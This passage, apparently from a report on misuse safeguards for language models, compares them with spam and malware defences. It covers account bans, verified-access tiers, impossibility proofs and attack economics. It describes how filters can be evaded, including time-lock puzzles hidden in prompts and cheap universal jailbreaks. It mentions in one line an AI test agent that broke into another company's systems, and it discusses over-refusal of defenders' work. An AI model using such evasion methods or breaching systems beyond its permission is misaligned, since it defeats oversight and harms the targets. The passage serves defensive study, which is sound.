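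From February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints low. Gmail applies the rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users, and sets the complaint limit at 0.3 percent. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. These figures measure compliance more than spam, because some of the drop came from legitimate senders who began signing their mail, and some spammers presumably did the same.

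Reputation has done at least as much for software downloads. In 2013, Moheeb Abu Rajab and colleagues at Google described CAMP, a system in the Chrome browser that judged a download mainly by where it came from and how often others had encountered it. Because CAMP didn't analyse the file's contents, changing a program's code did little to evade it. In a six-month trial with about 200 million users, its verdicts agreed close to 99 percent of the time with those of a system that ran the files and observed their behaviour. It also found thousands of previously unknown malicious programs a day.

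Code signing ties a program to a publisher, as DKIM ties a message to a domain. It fails when criminals obtain a publisher's key. In 2017, Doowon Kim and colleagues found 189 malware samples with valid signatures from 111 compromised certificates. They also found that some antivirus products trusted malware carrying an invalid signature copied from another program.

Allowlists are the strictest limit, because the computer runs only programs that an administrator has approved. This blocks new malware however well it is disguised, but it also blocks every harmless program that nobody has approved yet. Around 2011, Australia's signals intelligence agency estimated that four measures, none of which involves classifying content, would have prevented at least 85 percent of the intrusions it had dealt with. The four were allowlisting, two kinds of software patching, and restricting administrator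 rights.

These figures show that identity checks catch attacks that would get past a content classifier after rewording or repacking. The exact contribution of each kind of check is unclear, because large providers use both on every item.

### Closing accounts

For a language model developer, the simplest counterpart to a bad sender reputation is the account ban. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than 16 times as many. Misuse did not necessarily grow by that much, because one person may hold many accounts. The later total also covers breaches of several policies, including Anthropic's policy on which countries it serves, whereas the earlier page mentioned only the usage policy.

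Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic overturned about 1,000 of 35,000 appealed bans in the first period, or 3 percent, and reported about the same share for the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it overturned 42,000 of 398,000, or 11 percent. Those reversals were fewer than 4 in every 1,000 bans, but users appealed only about 35 in every 1,000. Some wrongly banned users probably opened another account or went elsewhere instead of appealing, so the true error rate could be higher.

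Bans are most useful when a person has reviewed the evidence behind them. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company had also shared information with governments and other firms. A single exchange with a scientist about dangerous biology may look like ordinary research, but investigators can consider an account's whole record, as a mail provider considers a domain's.

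### Verified access

Account checks can also let more work through. In the log-odds formula for spam filters, the odds before reading can be made to depend on who is asking:

log-odds(harmful) = log-odds for this kind of user + evidence from the text

Suppose 1 in 50 requests for a working exploit from the public is malicious, but only 1 in 5,000 from verified penetration testers is. A developer who blocks any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious would refuse the public and help the testers. Better analysis of the text alone could not achieve this, because a tester and a criminal may send identical requests.

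Anthropic applies this reasoning by keeping stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 than on Mythos 5, the version of the same model for vetted organisations. It says Fable 5 will block high-risk dual-use security work until there are "better controls to limit access to known good actors". In September 2026, Anthropic relaxed one restriction by allowing Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. It reported 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the model was now allowed to do work that had previously been blocked.

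Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. Access to Mythos for security work doesn't include this broader biology access, which has its own checks. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, Mythos 5.1 keeps the earlier restrictions on dual-use biology for anyone outside the invitation-only programme. Researchers outside it have had to use weaker Opus models for professional biology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is building a further programme with the US government and has enrolled its first participants.

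### OpenAI's arrangements for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released the model first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2026) which organisations got it first. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

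How much Astra will do depends partly on the account:

| User | Access | Extra controls |
|---|---|---|
| Account that OpenAI assesses as higher risk | Astra, refusing a broader range of security requests | Monitoring with a longer context |
| Ordinary user | Astra with its standard cyber safeguards | Standard monitoring |
| Daybreak Blue, for most defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards; advanced work with Astra to follow | Approval by OpenAI |
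| Daybreak Red, for authorised attack testing | GPT-5.6-Cyber from August 2026; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers from November | Approval by OpenAI; for GPT-6 Cyber, stricter identity and account security |

The first row is the closest parallel to sender reputation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra itself to adjust its refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI does not say how it assesses the risk or whether a user can challenge the assessment.

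Of the two Daybreak tiers, Blue unlocks work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches, while Red unlocks exploit development and security testing, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

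By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, only from approved networks, and it checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The network rule resembles SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send email for a domain.

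### What access checks cost

Offline monitoring requires stored conversations, but many businesses do not want their code or patients' data on a developer's servers. Anthropic plans to let enterprise customers store the data its safeguards use in cloud systems the customers control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Live classifiers can still run for these customers, but investigators have no past conversations to search when they learn of a new attack. Attackers who want to leave no record would also choose zero retention, so the developer has to decide who qualifies for it.

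Verification also leaves people out. An established security firm can easily prove its identity, but a student, a freelance bug hunter or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no credentials to show. Anthropic's plan for academic laboratories accepts only principal investigators, or their equivalents, at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can then add their own researchers. That rule is easy to administer, but it excludes an independent scientist doing the same work. OpenAI has set aside $1 billion to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, but this doesn't help organisations that cannot prove their identity.

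Verifying an account makes it more valuable to steal. In the earlier example, 1 in 5,000 exploit requests from verified testers was malicious. If thieves took over 1 in 1,000 of those accounts and used them as much as their owners had, the malicious share would rise about sixfold, past the developer's limit. Stricter login requirements and approved networks make theft harder. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI added such requirements for its newest security model. Tech Jacks Solutions, writing about an earlier version of the programme, noted that nobody had publicly tested the access controls against attackers.

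Trusted access can also go wrong without any theft, as when Anthropic left its biological weapons classifiers off for contractors' chats. The scientists Anthropic blocked in September might have passed a professional credential check. Verified users therefore still need monitoring, and some requests are dangerous enough to refuse no matter who asks.

### When other controls are worth more than a robust model

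Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should change the system around a model before they pay to make the model robust. Besides the usual loss of accuracy, robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. They compare the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model (left) and a robust one (right):

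cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* is how much less accurate the robust model is. The loss from an ordinary error is cₙ, and the loss from a successful attack is cₐ. The equation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is wrong as often on attacks as on other inputs.

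If both kinds of error cost the same, the two sides are equal when

z = A × p

If a classifier is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its inputs are attacks, a company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness, even if robust training is free. Many companies face fewer attacks than that. Raff and colleagues recommend that they train for ordinary accuracy and use other safeguards.

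They acknowledge that the answer changes when attacks cost far more than ordinary errors, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. If an attack costs *r* times as much, the same equation gives

z = A × p × r / (1 − p + p × r)

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example. If a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm, the developer should give up about a thousandth of a percentage point. If the attack does 10,000 times as much harm, the figure is 8.6 points. So even if one accepts the argument, a robust classifier is worth the loss for some kinds of misuse, including misuse that could contribute to mass casualties.

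The same formula also shows a benefit of access controls. If account checks kept out half of the attackers, the accuracy worth giving up would fall from 8.6 to 4.5 points, and ordinary users would get fewer false alarms. This assumes the remaining attackers are no more dangerous than those kept out. But bans and identity checks deter casual abusers first and leave those with money, patience or stolen credentials, so the average harm from a successful attack probably rises as the number of attacks falls.

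### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer. The developer has no account to close and no query history to inspect, and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer has also published the classifier, an attacker can test prompts against it in private, as malware authors test their code against antivirus products.

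Checks on a hosted model can therefore only keep attackers from capabilities that open-weight models lack. Once a downloadable model can do a task, an attacker can switch to it, so blocking the task on a hosted model mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Anthropic's rule for vulnerability searches on Fable 5, described earlier, already reflects this.

Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA. Their complaint is strongest for routine defensive work. For the hardest tasks, restrictions still give defenders time as long as hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones. Mythos and Daybreak give vetted defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before comparable open-weight models appear, but this helps only if the people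 who maintain vulnerable software have access.

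## Whether the contest between attackers and defenders settles

Email providers and spammers have adapted to each other for decades without either side winning, and so have antivirus companies and malware authors. A perfect defence is theoretically impossible, but a contest can still settle at a point where further attacks cost more than they earn. Bulk spam has come close to that point. Misuse of language models may not reach it, because some attackers do not care about profit and a single successful attack could be a disaster.

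### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly sort all other programs into viruses and non-viruses. By his definition, a virus is a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose someone has built a perfect detector, *D*. Cohen described a program that defeats it:

1. The program runs *D* on itself.
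2. If *D* reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and *D* is wrong.
3. If *D* reports no virus, the program infects other files, so it is a virus and *D* is wrong again.

Cohen used similar arguments to show that no procedure can always tell whether two altered copies of a virus are equivalent, and that watching a program's behaviour does not solve the problem. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several other malware analysis tasks that no program can perform correctly in every case, including detecting when a packed program unpacks itself.

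The proof applies to a detector that makes no mistakes, which antivirus companies never needed. A detector could flag every program that contains a copy of the detector, which would catch Cohen's example and inconvenience almost nobody. Cohen himself suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch most viruses. He also pointed out that every virus can be detected by some scheme and every scheme can be evaded by some virus, so viruses and defences might coexist in a balance.

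Every detector therefore has blind spots, but the proof does not establish how many there are or how much effort it takes to find one. An antivirus company's success depends on both.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for language models in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Some models will follow harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones.

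The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, and using more computers doesn't help. Their version asks for

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, *r* is a random number, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without the primes, a solver has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row. Suppose *n* is 77, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. The ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after dividing by 6 × 10 = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. The shortcut saves little here, but it saves almost everything when *t* is in the billions.

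In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle decrypts it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

The result depends on several assumptions:

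- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.
- The filter has much less computing time than the model.
- The filter's developer can send the model prompts but cannot inspect its internal workings.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter has to let them through.
- The model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption is the least realistic. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have sometimes preceded real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The researchers also proved two versions of their result that hold against much more powerful filters, but in both, the model and the attacker cooperate through a cryptographic key.

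Reading the model's answer gives a filter more information. Ball and colleagues proved that output filtering can fail too, even when the filter has more computing time than the model, but their proof covers only cases where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for making a known weapon are much easier to recognise, so the proof has little bearing on the main job of today's misuse classifiers.

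Some current safeguards also fall outside the proof's assumptions, although this is an inference. A linear probe reads the model's internal activations, and self-assessment runs the whole model, so it is no faster than the model it protects. Neither is guaranteed to work, but the proof is a stronger warning against relying on a small classifier that reads only the prompt than against these methods.

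### When disguising an attack stops paying

Both impossibility results ask whether an attack exists. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, asked whether an attack is worth the trouble. They modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. The filter's owner loses something from each mistake and pays for each feature the filter measures. The spammer gains when a message gets through but pays for every change made to disguise it, partly because a heavily altered message sells less. The spammer therefore disguises a message only if

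cost of the cheapest disguise that works < gain from getting the message through

If the contest between attackers and defenders is treated as a game, a natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified version, where each change to a message either carries a fixed penalty or is impossible. Finding it would require both sides to know the probability of every possible message, and the solution assumes that the opponent plays perfectly.

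One study of spam filtering modeled the contest as a sequence of moves. A filter is first trained on undisguised spam, the spammer chooses the cheapest disguise that beats it, and the filter's owner trains a new filter that expects the disguise. In the study's experiments, filters that anticipated the spammer could greatly outperform ordinary ones. The calculation assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which real opponents can only guess.

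Suppose a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages, one in every 100,000 delivered messages leads to a sale, and each sale earns $50. These figures are invented. The table shows the result as the filter improves.

| Share of spam delivered | Messages delivered | Average sales | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 5 | $150 profit |
| 20% | 200,000 | 2 | Break-even |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.5 | $75 loss |
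| 30%, with a disguise that halves sales per message | 300,000 | 1.5 | $25 loss |

At a delivery rate of 5 percent, 50,000 messages still get through, but the spammer loses money. The disguise in the last row evades the filter six times as often but is still unprofitable. A spammer who cares only about money would therefore give up.

### Choosing a filter before the spammer responds

Later researchers modelled the contest as what economists call a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and anticipates the attacker's response. In 2011, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer applied this model to spam filtering, with the filter's developer as the defender and the senders as the attackers.

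In the example above, suppose the developer can choose between a filter that delivers 25 percent of spam and a stricter one that delivers 19 percent but blocks slightly more legitimate mail. The stricter filter is only moderately better when tested on yesterday's mail. But the spammer earns $25 per million messages against the looser filter and loses $5 against the stricter one, so choosing the stricter filter could end the campaign. In practice, spammers have different costs and would drop out gradually as filters improve.

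Developers of language models have a reason to publicise how hard their safeguards are to break while keeping the details private, because an attacker who expects to waste a month may never start. This deters attackers only if they believe the claim, and anyone who can easily try a few prompts will probably test it.

### How little spam earned

In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues measured the economics of a real spam campaign. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases without taking any money. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700 in total.

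The pharmacy spam campaign earned less than $8 for every million messages sent. The researchers cited a market price of about $80 per million for sending spam, so a pharmacy that paid the full price would have spent ten times what it earned. They suggested that Storm's operators might be running the campaign themselves, which would make each message much cheaper. The researchers had observed only around 1.5 percent of the network, and they estimated that all of it could have earned about $3.5 million a year.

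Filters were one reason for spam's low return, and the difficulty of collecting payment was another. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed spam from message to sale, using three months of data and more than 100 test purchases. They found that a few banks processed the payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised medicines, software and replica goods in their study. A spammer can replace a web address in minutes, but finding another bank willing to take card payments takes longer and costs more.

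Damon McCoy and colleagues reported in 2012 that brand owners' complaints to the card networks had led banks to close merchant accounts used by sellers who advertised through spam. The closures badly disrupted several sellers and made spam unprofitable for them without improving any filter. The closest equivalent for language models would be a control on something the attacker needs after getting an answer, such as the laboratory supplies for a biological weapon. Such supplies, like merchant accounts, are much harder to disguise than text.

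### Where spam and malware stand now

Spam still made up about 47 percent of the world's email in 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky. The 85 percent figure quoted earlier for the late 2010s was counted differently, so the two do not show a trend. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures are right, at most about 15 million get through each day, roughly one for every hundred accounts. These are Google's own figures, and they leave out legitimate mail that Gmail wrongly blocks.

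The contest over bulk spam has settled in the sense that most people can use email without much trouble, but spammers still send enormous numbers of messages and providers still have to retrain their filters constantly. If a large provider stopped retraining, spam would soon become profitable again.

Targeted fraud has not settled in this way. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints of business email compromise in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or about $130,000 per complaint. In a typical case, a criminal impersonates a supplier or an executive and asks an employee to send money to a new account. The message may contain no links, attachments or other usual signs of spam. With an average loss that large, a criminal can profit even if they write each message individually and most attempts fail.

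Malware authors also continue to produce huge numbers of files. Kaspersky detected about 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024 and about 500,000 a day in 2025. Many are altered copies of existing malware, so the count reflects how easy it is to make new versions more than how many attacks succeed. Ransomware payments are a better measure of harm. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated them at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. Better backups, police action and victims' refusal to pay probably all contributed to the drop, so it can't be attributed to antivirus software alone.

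Some attackers have stopped using malware for much of their work. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that 79 percent of the intrusions it detected in 2024 involved no malware, compared with 40 percent in 2019. The intruders used stolen passwords and the victims' own administration tools instead. The figures come from the company's own customers and detection methods, but they suggest that malware detectors became good enough to push attackers towards methods that a file scanner cannot catch. The equivalent for language models would be asking ordinary-looking dual-use questions instead of inventing better jailbreaks.

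### When one success is too many

Criminals who use language models to make money should respond to costs roughly as spammers do. If a jailbreak costs more than the fraud or ransomware it supports can earn, most will look for something else. Someone who wants to kill many people will stop only when the money, skill or time runs out. In the model by Dalvi and colleagues, this attacker's gain from success would be so large that almost any disguise would be worth its cost.

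Even a small leak is therefore dangerous. Suppose *N* people a year seriously try to cause mass harm with a model's help. Each has a chance *s* of getting that help past the safeguards and then a chance *k* of turning it into a successful attack. If the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one successful attack in a year = 1 − (1 − s × k)ᴺ

If 100 people try each year, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards and then a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9 percent a year, or 39 percent over ten years. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but a classifier that stops 95 percent of attackers could still leave a serious risk. If the attackers kept trying until half of them got through, the yearly chance would rise to 39 percent, which is why it matters so much to test classifiers against attackers who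 adapt.

Cutting any one of the three numbers to a tenth of its value reduces the yearly risk to about 0.5 percent. Better classifiers reduce *s*, while deterrence and police work reduce *N*. Controls on dangerous materials and the difficulty of the work reduce *k*.

Carrying out an attack can be difficult even with money and trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, but when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, it harmed nobody because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later, its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. The case suggests that attackers of this kind are rare and often make mistakes, but may try again. A capable model could help them find their mistakes, so it might raise *k* as well as *s*.

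Defenders also benefit when an attack takes longer. Suppose an attacker needs the same jailbreak for 60 days, and the developer has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing and blocking it. The jailbreak would have only about a 5 percent chance of lasting the full 60 days, or about 55 percent if the daily chance of blocking were 1 percent. Someone who needs only one day's help would succeed 95 percent of the time even at the higher detection rate. Monitoring therefore protects better against long projects than quick ones, unless the attacker can finish the work with a new jailbreak.

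Unlike developers of misuse classifiers, spam providers were also able to find the right balance by trial and error, with millions of missed messages a day to learn from and little harm from each. A classifier for biological weapons may run for years without a known failure, either because it works or because nobody capable has tried to get past it. Its developers have to get most of their evidence from people they invite to attack it.

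### What the experts expect

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has become more optimistic. He spent about a decade arguing that researchers would not solve the problem of attacks on machine-learning systems. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview from 2026, he said that defenders now seem to have the advantage when attackers want detailed help over many messages. He gave two reasons:

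- An attacker has to get past several kinds of safeguard repeatedly, including classifiers, the model's own refusals and account bans.
- The model has to understand the harmful goal and keep helping for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing, which is much harder to arrange than making an image classifier mislabel a picture.

Gleave added that a jailbroken model often still describes the harmful goal in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch an attack that is not evident from the prompt or the answer.

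FAR.AI usually needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in even the strongest models, and he thinks a government or a rich criminal gang could do the same. But he compares jailbreaks with zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. An attacker can use one quietly for a while, but heavy use gets it noticed, and developers can retrain a separate classifier quickly. Jailbreaks should therefore take a lot of work to find and not last long.

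According to The Cognitive Revolution, Cambridge researchers found that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives and taught one another to jailbreak the models. Gleave doubts that such groups are determined, expert jailbreakers, so stronger safeguards could deter them.

The main evidence against Gleave's optimism is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers without ruining the model's answers, although account monitoring might still stop it. Gleave was judging from experience, because FAR.AI's published tests left out attacks of this kind.

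When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it wrote that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any AI model, and compared jailbreaks with the vulnerabilities that all software contains. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that someone would likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. The company aims to make narrow jailbreaks the only easy ones, make universal ones very expensive, and shut down successful attacks quickly. It initially kept Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, though some customers can now opt out.

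Anthropic had a reason to stress that perfection is impossible, because it was arguing that the government should not have taken a model off the market over one narrow jailbreak. It said that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Independent commentators partly agreed. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* (2026) argued that people who work closely with language models know the models can always be hacked, and that the useful questions are how serious a breach is and how fast the developer responds.

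More than 100 security experts and technology executives also asked the government to lift the export controls. According to The Decoder, they argued in their letter that other models could find software flaws too, and that the controls deprived defenders of good tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Their argument concerns how much a jailbreak matters when other models can do the same work, and it would hold even if Fable 5 could be made impossible to jailbreak.

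Gleave and Anthropic agree more than they appear to. Defenders can have the advantage over most attackers even though a perfect classifier is impossible, just as Gmail can be usable without blocking every spam message. Their arguments leave open whether the remaining risk is acceptable for weapons that could cause mass casualties. The Decoder noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that a jailbreak might become a matter of life or death. If he is right, a defence that makes jailbreaks rare and difficult is valuable but may not be enough.

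Gleave is also less optimistic about dual-use work. He thinks developers have to allow many such requests, because refusing them would harm legitimate users, and that some abuse will follow. He said that when an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders analysing the attack had to use an open-weight model because the closed models refused to help.

### The weakest provider

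An attacker whom one company refuses can try another. For someone who can use any of several models, the cost of getting help is roughly

cost of misuse = lowest cost of breaking any model that can do the job

Attackers can choose the model that is cheapest to break, so improving the strongest safeguards does not raise their lowest cost. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not affect an attacker who can get the same answers from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI broke for under $300 each. Bringing the safeguards on those two models up to Fable 5's level would raise that attacker's cost at least fiftyfold.

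If only the best models can perform a task, an attacker cannot substitute a less capable model with weaker safeguards. How hard it is to jailbreak the least guarded model that can do the task also depends on the subject, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted biology jailbreaks notably better than those for chemical or explosive weapons. Every attempt gives a developer a chance to notice the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race between finding a weak model, giving up, and attracting enough attention to be caught.

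In November 2008, two internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers included the operators of several large spam networks. By most counts, the world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight. It returned to roughly its old level within months as the spammers moved to other hosts, so cutting off this weak provider gave defenders only temporary relief.

FAR.AI wants every developer to meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand and relies entirely on defences that other developers already use. Governments could require it of companies that sell to them, but nothing yet compels a developer to meet it, and companies disagree about which failures matter. Gleave said that one developer might treat a jailbreak as an emergency, while another had replied that the same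 kind of output was not on its roadmap. He suggests that companies privately share examples of requests their models should refuse, which would make it easier for the weaker ones to catch up.

Gleave expects that if all hosted models became hard to break, extremists would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI tries to break each leading open-weight model that comes out and has always succeeded within a few hours. An agreement among American companies would therefore not be enough. Gleave thinks the United States and China could accept common safety standards in return for access to each other's markets, but neither has agreed to this.

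A developer can also leave dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data, so that a jailbroken model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. According to Gleave, other developers hesitate because training a model from scratch is the most expensive stage and they don't want to risk spoiling it. He estimates that testing the approach would cost about $100,000 for a small model and $2 million for a much larger one, which is little compared with a frontier developer's budget. By inference, the method should suit biology better than cybersecurity, since a model that can write good software already has much of what it needs to attack software. Removing the data would make the model less useful to biologists.

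### When both sides automate

AI makes both attack and defence cheaper, so its effect on the balance between them depends on which cost falls further. In the invented spam example, the spammer broke even when the filter delivered 20 percent of messages. If automation cut the cost of sending a million messages from $100 to $20, the spammer would break even at 4 percent. If it also wrote personal messages that sold ten times as well, the break-even point would drop to 0.4 percent. To keep spam unprofitable, the filter would have to cut the share of messages it delivers by a factor of fifty.

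In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent test phishing emails to 101 people. Of those who received a message that a language model had researched and written on its own, 54 percent clicked on a link. Messages by human experts did equally well, and ordinary bulk phishing got 12 percent. The study was small, and it measured clicks rather than money lost. But if a machine can write a targeted message as well as an expert, criminals can send targeted fraud in bulk, without the skilled labor that was the main limit on it.

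Defenders automate too. Linear probes use so little compute that developers can screen every exchange, and automated attackers such as the one in DARWIN help developers find weaknesses before outsiders do. Gleave also suggests requiring a minimum deposit for each account on a hosted model. Users would not have to prove their identity, but creating thousands of fake accounts would become expensive, which would offset some of what attackers save through automation.

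Outside the model, Gleave expects the balance between attackers and defenders to differ by subject. In cybersecurity, AI could eventually help defenders rewrite old software in languages that prevent common memory errors and prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended. A program fixed this way stays fixed against that kind of attack, so the defender's work accumulates. The danger lies in the transition. He has heard of hospitals that take more than a year to update their operating systems, and he thinks they will need to do it within days once attackers can find and exploit flaws automatically.

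Defenders against biological weapons have no equivalent of a software update. AI may speed up vaccine design, but companies still need time to run clinical trials, manufacture the vaccine and deliver it. Gleave therefore sees model safeguards against biological weapons mainly as a way to gain time for better public defences. That time is useful only if governments and companies build those defences before open-weight models can give attackers the help that the safeguards block.
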